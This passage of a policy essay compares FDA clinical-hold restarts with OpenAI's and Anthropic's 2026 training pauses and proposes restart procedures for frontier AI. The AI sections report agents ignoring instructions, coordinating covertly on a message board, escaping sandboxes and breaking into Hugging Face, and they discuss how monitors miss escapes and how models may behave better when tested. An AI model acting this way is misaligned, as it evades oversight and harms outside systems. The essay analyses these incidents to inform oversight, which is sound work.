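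In a letter that August, *Re: "Moving Forward After Two Deaths in a Gene Therapy Trial of Myotubular Myopathy"* (2020), Shieh, Bönnemann and colleagues reported that the three boys were older and heavier than most of the others, so they had received more virus in total, and that all three had probably had cholestasis before treatment. The investigators had seen no comparable harm in six boys on the lower dose. Animal tests had not revealed the risk, even in monkeys given more than twice the higher dose.

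The FDA lifted the hold on 23 December, after 230 days. Astellas could use only the lower dose, a little over a third of the higher one. Doctors also had to monitor the liver more closely and use medicines that help children with other kinds of cholestasis.

Six boys were too few to show that the lower dose was safe. Three of the 17 boys on the higher dose (about 18%) had died. Even if the lower dose were equally dangerous, the chance of no deaths among six boys would be (14/17)⁶, or 31%. The investigators would have needed 16 boys on the lower dose to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death at that rate, and enrolling that many could have taken years because the disease is so rare.

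Astellas treated one more boy, the "first and only participant dosed" since the restart (Astellas, 2021). On 1 September 2021, it paused the trial because his liver tests were abnormal, and the FDA imposed a second hold two days later. The boy died on 9 September.

The boy was two and a half years old and weighed 14.7 kilograms. His total dose was about a third of the smallest dose given to any of the other three, so neither his size nor a large dose could explain his death. But he shared their history of cholestasis. ChartExchange reported that an ultrasound of his liver before treatment was normal, so the scan had not revealed the danger.

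The trial's entry checks also failed to detect the danger. They covered two liver enzymes and blood-filled cavities in the liver, which were the disease's known liver risk when the trial began. All four boys who died had passed them. By August 2020, the investigators had identified earlier cholestasis as something the affected boys shared, but the trial still admitted a boy with the same history after the restart.

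Excluding every boy with signs of earlier liver or bile disease would have been hard to justify, because more than half of the participants had such signs and many had tolerated the treatment. But the trial could have restarted with a few boys who had no such history. Monitoring was a poor substitute, because doctors had no treatment that reliably stopped the liver failure once it began. Drugs that suppress the immune system had no apparent benefit in the four boys who died.

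The slow restart limited the number of boys at risk, since only one received AT132 in the eight months between the two holds. Astellas first responded to the second hold in late 2022, according to GEN's *Staying the Course*. A 2025 review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, still described the hold as ongoing.

### Wrong cause, weak remedy or new harm

A restart can fail because the sponsor misdiagnosed the cause, because the remedy was too weak, or because a different harm appeared. JCAR015 is mainly a case of misdiagnosis, since brain swelling continued without fludarabine. The AT132 failure looks more like a case of a remedy that was too weak. The smaller dose may well have reduced the danger for most boys, but not enough to protect one whose liver was already vulnerable. The investigators also misdiagnosed the cause to the extent that they put too much weight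 on dose and body size.

An earlier hold on JCAR015 comes closest to a case in which a new harm appeared after the hold was lifted. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA stopped the therapy's first trial in 2014 after two patients died of cytokine release syndrome, a severe immune reaction, and lifted the hold after changes to enrolment and dosing. Two years later, patients in ROCKET died of brain swelling. The two harms may be related, because both are known side effects of CAR T cells. If so, the 2014 changes addressed one effect of a problem that later caused another.

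| Failure | Example | Evidence that might reveal it before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | JCAR015 in 2016 | milder cases of the same harm in patients without the suspected cause |
| Weak remedy | AT132 in 2020 | results from enough patients under the proposed conditions, including those at highest risk |
| New harm | JCAR015 in 2014, possibly | a wider review of side effects, including those that have not yet killed anyone |

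Records of untreated boys could have supplied some of the evidence missing for AT132. Before the trial, 34 boys with the disease had joined a study that followed them without treatment. Twelve had at least one episode of raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver is not clearing bile normally. Testing all the boys for bile acids, which the investigators now recommend considering, might also have identified those at risk better than enzyme tests and ultrasound. Together, the records and the tests could have shown which boys not to treat first, though they would not have established a safe dose.

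A death or illness after a restart may also be unrelated to the restart. In the early 2000s, French researchers stopped a gene therapy trial for boys born without a working immune system after some of them developed leukaemia. They later resumed the trial but stopped it again when another boy developed leukaemia. He had received the therapy before the first halt, so a stricter restart criterion could not have protected him.

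### Why two trials cannot give an error rate

JCAR015 and AT132 are well known because patients died after the trials restarted. Trials that resume safely get much less attention, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often the FDA lifts a hold too early. Two failures would be a rate of 10% if the agency had let 20 comparable trials restart, but 0.5% if it had let 400 restart.

The best available starting point for estimating how often deaths follow lifted holds is the 33 announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. The FDA lifted about 80% of them, or roughly 26, presumably including AT132's first hold. If so, at least one in 26 lifted holds, or about 4%, was followed by a death from the therapy. The true share could be higher, because ruling out later deaths would require following all the other trials.

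Even that would cover only the holds that companies announced. The FDA's own totals aren't a good denominator either, because they include holds on trials that had not yet treated anyone. A fair comparison would include only trials that had already harmed patients, because lifting a hold after three deaths is a different decision from lifting one over a missing manufacturing test.

Lifting a hold also does not immediately restart a trial. The FDA ended a seven-month hold on another Astellas gene therapy, AT845 for Pompe disease, but the company still had clinical and regulatory work to do before it could treat anyone, according to Fierce Biotech's *Astellas, after years of gene therapy woes, gets rare boost*. If a company never resumes a trial, the absence of later deaths is not evidence that the approval was sound.

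A small trial may see no deaths after it restarts, even if the remedy was poor. If each patient still has a 5% risk of death and the trial treats ten more people, the chance that none of them dies is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so most such mistakes would look like successes. But some patients with a fatal disease will die after any restart, even if the therapy is harmless. Counting deaths without examining their causes can therefore make the FDA's decisions to lift holds look better or worse than they were.

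### What a longer hold would cost

Sponsors and patients can reply that waiting is also dangerous. When the first AT132 hold ended, Astellas' *Hold lifted by FDA on ASPIRO Clinical Trial of AT132* (2020) emphasised that the disease had no treatment. About half of patients die in their first 18 months, and another 25% of those who survive infancy die by age ten, according to Global Genes' *Astellas Publishes Preliminary Results of Gene Therapy Trial Where Four Children Died* (2023).

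Those figures imply that a newborn has roughly a 25% chance of dying during a hold as long as the first one, if the risk is spread evenly over the 18 months. For a boy who has survived infancy, the same calculation gives about 2%. Four (17%) of the 24 boys who received AT132 died, and the youngest was two and a half. The argument for a quick restart is therefore much stronger for babies than for older boys, who were the ones dying after treatment. It would have made sense to consider age when deciding whom to treat first, though the trial had treated too few babies to show that AT132 was safe for them.

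Waiting leads to more deaths only if the treatment prevents them, and the trial had not established that it does. By February 2022, three of 14 untreated boys had died (21%), close to the rate among the treated boys. The groups were small and mostly not randomised, and the untreated boys were younger on average, so the comparison can't show whether AT132 lengthens life. But the treatment clearly helped many boys in other ways. More than 80% of those treated came off their ventilators, and some learned to walk, while none of the untreated boys did either, BioPharma Dive reported. A family might reasonably accept a serious risk for these benefits if doctors explained the deaths and whether their son had the same warning signs.

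The patients in Juno's trial also had little time. Half of them died within about eight months, so a six-month hold could have taken up most of a patient's remaining life. But Juno's competitors Kite Pharma and Novartis were running trials of other CAR T-cell therapies, and Juno was testing other versions of its own. Not every patient could have joined one of those trials, but where a similar therapy was available, keeping JCAR015 on hold would have done less harm than the prognosis suggests.

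## How OpenAI and Anthropic ended their training pauses in 2026

OpenAI restarted halted AI work at least five times in the months up to October 2026 without needing anyone's permission, whereas Juno and Astellas needed the FDA's permission to restart their trials.

### A long-running model returns to limited use

The earliest of these decisions concerned a model's use rather than its training. OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and it proved unusually persistent. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI suspended access because its existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

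OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Staff checked the monitor by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

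A replay is a sensible restart test because it checks the repair against the failure that caused the halt. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not misbehave again in a replay, and a replay in which it behaves well doesn't show whether the monitor works. The result also depended on OpenAI's own view of what counts as minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to access other employees' machines for no good reason. An outside reviewer might have rated that as more serious.

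OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, several weeks after the restart.

### A repair that missed the larger problem

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered on the same day that its agents had been attacking Hugging Face. Earlier that month, OpenAI had halted and restarted the evaluations involved. By 4 July, heavy agent activity had caused an outage on an internal server. OpenAI later reported that its security team had closed a known hole, removed exposed login credentials and later rebuilt the server, and that the cybersecurity evaluations had resumed.

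The agents had also been sharing information on an improvised message board. Rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect. By 13 July the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Like Juno, OpenAI corrected one plausible cause within days. It treated the outage as a security fault, and its repairs did not address why the agents were working together to get around their restrictions.

### Releasing the work one piece at a time

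After the discovery, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Each training, testing or data-processing job then had to meet new requirements before it could resume. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code written by a model, and network barriers designed so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

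OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all RL training and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. It had previously concentrated the monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The company estimated that the new system added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research in the move to the new environments. That order makes sense, as a partial clinical hold can, because the work that resumes first should help produce the evidence needed to resume the rest.

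OpenAI had a second reason for the halt. On 7 August it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

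This second reason made the restart criterion stricter. Repairing the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack would have addressed only the cause of that incident. OpenAI also had to prepare for a more capable model that had not been involved in the attack, so it reviewed its research environments more widely.

OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training, announced on 18 August, had begun in late July. The largest RL run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, attributes the restart to the completion of new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, which suggests that the decision depended more on whether each environment was ready than on run size.

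OpenAI had said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before the largest run went ahead, but it did not publish how much would be enough. It reported one relevant test, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Researchers checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

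That is a large improvement, but OpenAI presented it in support of Astra's release, not as the condition for the August restart. A result of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer tests. If there were 100, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. In a training run with 100,000 attempts at tasks, even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten incidents.

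Outside opinion on the August pause was mixed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios reported. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate but said its length and thoroughness would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Forlini thought the new rules were hard to judge while OpenAI had not yet published a full account of the attack.

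### Anthropic's narrower halt

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its reinforcement learning environments.

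An RL environment is a set of tasks with their tools and grader. A developer can remove risky environments and keep training on the rest, much as the FDA can suspend one part of a trial. So Anthropic could report these halts without contradicting its view that it did not need to stop training its models.

The narrower approach also fits the cause of Anthropic's incidents. According to Axios, its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests because they had internet access by mistake. Correcting the faulty test setup addresses that specific cause, and a developer can check the correction directly. But the same mistake can occur in any other setup, so checking only the faulty ones would not be enough. OpenAI's next incident also began with a configuration error.

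### The second pause

News reports give different dates for that incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. OpenAI's technical report gives 20 September, according to Kahn, and IT之家 found the same date in OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November. The later date also fits the length of the halt, because 11 days before 1 October is 20 September, so the syndicated report probably dropped the zero from "20".

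OpenAI stopped the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. On 25 September it disclosed the incident and said the pause would last until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were clearer than those of the August restart, and OpenAI published them before meeting them. But they did not include a required result for the red-teaming.

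The exercise revealed several flaws that could let agents escape, and OpenAI fixed them. It then resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, but did not allow models to access the live internet during training. That rule helps only if the barriers work, since the model in the September incident was not supposed to have internet access either.

The Tribune quoted OpenAI's assurance that its testers had found no easy escape route hidden from the monitors. That assurance does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

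The table compares the dates for OpenAI's five restarts.

| Halted work | Restarted | Length of halt | Restart made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | several weeks before 20 July | not stated | 20 July |
| Cybersecurity evaluations | early July | days | 26 August |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | by 18 August | two weeks | 18 August |
| Largest RL run | 28 August | more than two weeks | 1 September |
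| Training and use of the most capable models | 1 October | 11 days | 23 October |

OpenAI announced the September halt within five days but took 22 days to announce that training had resumed. It may have had a good reason to delay the technical details. During the red-teaming it had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have exploited before users had a corrected version, as The Straits Times explained. But OpenAI could have announced the restart without mentioning Brotli.

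In its posts about the long-running model and the August run, OpenAI also did not name the person or committee that approved the restarts. Under its framework, the company's leadership would normally make that decision on the advice of its safety group.

### A weak criterion or a working alarm

The September incident happened 23 days after the largest run restarted. If the August requirements had limited such incidents to one a year on average, the chance of one within 23 days would have been about 6%. If they had limited them to one a month, it would have been 54%. The short interval is therefore some evidence that the requirements were too weak.

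The September incident would be stronger evidence if the model involved had come from the run restarted on 28 August, but the published accounts do not establish that. Other work had resumed earlier, so the safeguards may have held for longer than 23 days. Better monitoring also reveals incidents that staff would previously have missed. Forlini reported that before the Hugging Face attack, agents had been leaving one another notes for months without staff knowing.

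The red-teaming results are stronger evidence against the August decision. OpenAI had red-teamed its research environments during the first pause, but a few weeks later its agents found several ways out. Either the earlier tests missed these weaknesses or later changes created them. OpenAI said that the September incident had "exposed a gap" in its network controls, and Kahn concluded that the August improvements were insufficient.

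The alarm seems to have worked better. OpenAI says its monitor detected the September incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The company deserves some credit for then stopping much more than the affected run while under commercial pressure to continue.

But one detection doesn't show how reliable the monitor is. If a company learns of escapes mainly from its monitor, the monitor's record will look almost perfect no matter how many it misses. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote. If Transluce was right, the disclosed incident may not have been the only one.

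On balance, the August criterion was too weak on containment, even though the alarm worked in the one case OpenAI has described. A good alarm limits the harm from a premature restart, but an agent can still do damage before anyone responds. Under the August rules, the monitoring system could take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, and staff then had another 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm.

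### What outsiders checked

Two outside reviews took place around the August restart, but neither tested the whole repaired system. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) published the findings on 26 August, two days before the largest run restarted. The investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so it could help explain the attack but not show whether the new safeguards worked.

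The second review, from 21 July to 11 August, tested OpenAI's monitoring. One person from each organisation had access to the company's code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system as it stood on or before 21 July, not the changes then under way. The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Besides the weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions, they found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions.

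OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen the system. But METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published a summary on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

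The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November may allow more independent checking. METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. The evaluator will have access to saved versions of the model and to training and monitoring records. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

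Critics say OpenAI promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can talk only to some of its staff. The evaluators also won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, who used to work at OpenAI, said he had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised in public.

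The most important gap for a restart is that no evaluator has the job of checking whether the company met its own conditions before it resumed, although METR may discover that a model misbehaved during training. California's lawsuit raises a related doubt. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported.

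### Safety cases and stages of access

OpenAI has since made its restart conditions more formal. Its safety case guidelines, published on 28 September, cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research workload in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

A central system called Control Room gives each job an identification number and checks that the job is still authorised each time it requests output from a model. If someone stops the job, Control Room blocks further requests. Requests are also blocked if Control Room fails, although in November OpenAI was still extending that protection beyond its frontier research.

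This makes it harder to restart a stopped job by accident or without telling anyone. The system can confirm that a job has approval, but a person, presumably someone at OpenAI, still has to judge whether the evidence in the safety case justified that approval.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into three stages. In the research stage, the model trains in isolated environments without live internet access. The work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI no longer relies on staff to decide within 30 minutes whether to stop the work after that kind of breach.

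In the second stage, employees use the model and can give it wider access to the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring than on isolation. In the third stage, OpenAI releases the model to customers and adds protection against misuse.

These stages resemble those of a drug trial or a reactor start-up, and they have the same weakness. Good behaviour in training without internet access is limited evidence of how a model would behave with it. OpenAI's long-running model had passed the company's existing tests before its unwanted behaviour appeared in use.

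OpenAI also wants its competitors to accept similar conditions. In early December it proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. It argued that a developer that pauses alone can lose ground to rivals. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained what a developer must do to pass.

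## Writing a restart procedure for frontier AI training

OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks does not name anyone to judge the evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the company does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Existing law does little to settle these questions, because most of it concerns released models rather than training.

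### What law and proposals provide

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to new models. It does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. Neither the order nor the accord creates a power to stop a training run or sets a rule for restarting one.

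California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It gives no agency the power to halt training, so it has no rule for ending a halt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois has added annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), but these are too infrequent to help with a restart decision that takes days or weeks.

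Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also make the company's safety commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Such a decision is the closest the Act comes to a restart approval, but it settles a dispute about a model already on the market. The article sets no test or deadline for lifting a restriction, and it does not mention halted training.

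Two members of the US Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government shut down AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model's users or computing power before suspending it, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and officials could inspect its sites and records. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that an operator offers to others. It would probably not cover an unreleased model in training, or the restart of that training.

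Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more relevant proposal on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reported that he wants authorities to be able to block training or internal use under clear procedures. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, but otherwise it would presumably end on its own. By contrast, a block on a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards would presumably last until the developer met the standard. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

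Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban needs no restart rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) includes one, as it would keep a prohibition in place until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. It doesn't specify who would judge whether that consensus exists.

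The companies' own frameworks come closest to covering training. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. These can serve as a restart criterion, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. It was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough. However, Amodei calls such measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

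### The seven choices for a training run

A halt can stop one run, every job that shares the suspected fault, or all work on models above a certain capability. Stopping one run is the least disruptive option and suits a fault in that run's own tasks. A wider halt makes sense when jobs share servers or a network. During OpenAI's September red-teaming, agents moved between systems and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The halt order should also cover internal use of the saved model, because employees can keep running it after training stops.

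The restart criterion can be as loose as a company's own confidence. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reported that in September OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This criterion leaves room for judgement, but outsiders can't check whether the company has met it. A waiting period is easy to check, but it can pass without anyone learning anything. Anthropic is testing a 14-day period after training during which it will not use a new frontier model to make the next generation more capable. Required test results are harder to specify in advance, but they give the developer a target that others can verify.

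A cause-specific remedy is hard to define after a capability finding. An ability to break into computers isn't a faulty part that can be replaced, and the developer may want to keep it for defensive work. The restart criterion therefore has to concern the safeguards around the model. How far reviewers should search beyond the known weakness depends on the same quantities as in the break-even model for reactors.

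Once a safety problem has been found, the burden of proof should fall on the developer rather than on whoever wants the halt to continue, because the developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who understand them. The developer can't prove that a model will never do harm, but it can show that the model has passed specified tests. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block development. A high bar has some merit before anyone has found a problem, because it makes it harder for officials to stop a company for political reasons.

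The decision to restart training could go to the company's leadership, its board, an industry body or a government agency. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would have technical expertise, but its founders would be the companies under review. Amodei suggests that a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set the thresholds. Such a body would be more independent of the companies, but it would answer to a president who has said the country is not going to be "putting on brakes".

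Whoever decides on the restart needs a deadline. The FDA's 30-day deadline would be long for a company that recently completed an entire halt in 11 days. Two weeks might be enough if the reviewers already knew the company's systems, which is one reason to have outside evaluators working there before anything goes wrong. As with a clinical hold, the review period should start only when the developer has responded to every deficiency.

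Host consent is a poor model for an outside veto on restarting AI training, because an escaped agent can harm organisations anywhere and people who live near a data centre face no special danger from it. Evaluators or a security agency could hold the veto instead, but developers who choose their own evaluators would then have a reason to choose agreeable ones. A weaker rule would require the company to answer an evaluator's objections in writing before it restarts. Anyone with a full veto should have to state their reasons by a deadline, which Niigata's governor never had to do.

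A staged resumption can raise the amount of computing, the number of agents working at once, or their access to tools and networks. More computing reveals behaviour that appears as the model improves, and wider access tests the barriers. Raising only one of these at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

Triggers for a new halt can be events, such as any contact with the live internet, or judgements that a model's behaviour looks dangerous. Software can stop a run as soon as a listed event occurs. Human judgement can catch problems that nobody listed, but staff with a deadline may persuade themselves not to stop. A sensible rule would let any monitoring engineer stop a run but only the deciding body restart it. Staff should still be able to clear a proven false alarm quickly, perhaps within a day, or they may hesitate to stop a run at all.

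### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a developer is partway through a reinforcement learning run. The rest of the run would take 50 days at full speed and include 10 million attempts at tasks, so each day would use 2% of the remaining planned compute. On 1 March 2027, staff find that a saved version of the model breaks out of a copy of its training environment in 6 of 50 attempts.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Remaining compute used so far |
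|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer halts the run and all internal use of the model | 0% |
| 5 March | Outside reviewers send written grounds listing three deficiencies | 0% |
| 26 March | The developer responds | 0% |
| 30 March | The reviewers return the response because it omits one deficiency | 0% |
| 9 April | The developer sends a complete response, and a 14-day clock starts | 0% |
| 23 April | The reviewers let the run continue to 1% | 0% |
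| 27 April | After checking the logs, they let it continue to 10% | 1% |
| 7 May | They let the rest of the run proceed | 10% |
| 19 May | A job contacts an outside server, and the run stops automatically | 34% |

The letter of 5 March lists the concerns and the results that would resolve them. The training environment shares a server with other jobs, so the developer must separate it and then show no escapes in 300 new attempts. The monitor missed four of the six escapes, so it must now catch at least 95 of 100 staged ones. Nobody has checked whether the model holds back during tests, so the developer must compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary training. The developer forgets to include this comparison in its first response and loses two weeks as a result.

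The first halt lasts 53 days. The developer accounts for 31 of them and the reviewers for 22, so each side can see how much of the delay it caused. The published dates for Japan's reactor reviews don't allow that calculation.

If the model still escaped 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that the rate has fallen well below the original 12%. But if one attempt in 2 million still led to an escape, the remaining 10 million attempts would produce five escapes on average. The chance of at least one would be about 5% by the end of the 1% stage, 39% by the end of the 10% stage, and 82% by 34% of the compute.

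In this example, the early stages would probably go well even though the remaining danger was serious. These stages are better at revealing a failed repair. If the escape rate were one in 10,000, the 1% stage alone would almost certainly reveal it. For much rarer escapes, the developer has to rely on the trigger and on how quickly the run stops.

The halt of 19 May starts the procedure again. The new review should cover every job in the same environment, because the earlier review missed something there. If the cause is one wrong network setting, the developer can correct it and check the same setting elsewhere. The reviewers also have to decide whether training may continue from the latest saved version or must go back to an earlier one.

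### If silence means release

Suppose the reviewers are late. On 23 April they are still working through the monitoring data, and they need until 7 May to finish.

If the run must stay stopped until the reviewers answer, the developer loses two more weeks. If it can restart without their answer, it starts on 23 April at full speed, because nobody has set any stages. By 7 May it would have used 28% of the remaining compute and made 2.8 million attempts. At one escape per 2 million attempts, the model would have a 75% chance of escaping at least once before the reviewers answered.

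Automatic release would also give the developer a reason to send reviewers more data than they can review near the deadline. It could lead reviewers to protect themselves by refusing approval, as FDA reviewers can when the deadline on a new application is near.

The reasons for keeping a clinical hold in place when the FDA is late apply here too. As a compromise, if no decision arrived by the deadline, the developer could start only the 1% stage, with no internet access. This would let the developer begin producing evidence while the chance of an escape during that stage stayed at about 5%. Going beyond 1% would still require a decision, and a senior official would have to explain publicly why the decision was late.

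### Where the comparison with reactors and drugs is weak

Rivals can keep training while one developer waits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having a "real competitive cost", and the company says it doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. Drug companies also lose ground during a hold, but a rival's drug doesn't endanger the patients in the halted trial, whereas a careless AI developer could endanger everyone. A halt that gives such a developer the lead might therefore increase the total risk. This argument works only if the rival is both careless and close behind, and a company that wants to restart has an incentive to assume both.

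After Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered inspections at every American reactor of the same type. An AI regulator could follow this precedent and make all developers check for a fault that stopped one of them. Without a regulator, the companies would have to coordinate among themselves. Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

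There is also no agreed measure of a model's safety. Belgian engineers could compare a calculated temperature with a limit of 132°C. OpenAI proposes to base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity measures capability rather than safety, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate it differently, UA.News reported. Reviewers don't need a single safety score to approve a restart. As in the FDA's hold letters, they can list specific deficiencies and the evidence that would resolve each one. They should set the required results before they see the data, because otherwise each side will favour the standard that suits it.

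A model may behave better when it can tell a test from ordinary work, whereas testing steel does not make it tougher. If the model in the example recognised the 300 attempts as a test, the clean result would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. Its written reasoning may not reveal that it recognised the test. Forlini reported that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, although Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

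Regulators have faced a similar problem with people. After the cheating at Three Mile Island, the licensing board required unannounced checks, and the Hamaoka case showed why reviewers need the raw data. Reviewers of a model could likewise place opportunities to escape among ordinary training tasks and read the complete logs. OpenAI's monitoring also includes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These detectors may help because they don't depend on what the model writes, but reviewers would still have to test how often they miss something.

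Trained weights can also be copied, so even after one run stops, an employee could start the model on other computers or a thief could steal it. The NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel, and the FDA makes a sponsor dispose of unused drugs when the agency terminates an IND. An order halting training should similarly control custody of the weights by listing every saved copy, who can use it, and where. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, Mynavi News reported. Copying also helps with a restart, because evaluators can test a duplicate in isolation while the original stays untouched.

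Finally, a patient may get worse during a clinical hold and a reactor's pumps age during a shutdown, but a saved model doesn't deteriorate while training is halted. The developer can also use its chips for other work, so the halt costs less than the price of the idle hardware suggests. Most of the remaining loss comes from the developer falling behind rivals and users getting the benefits later. Timing the applicant and the reviewers separately is still useful, because it shows how much of that loss a faster review could avoid.

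### Who should approve a restart

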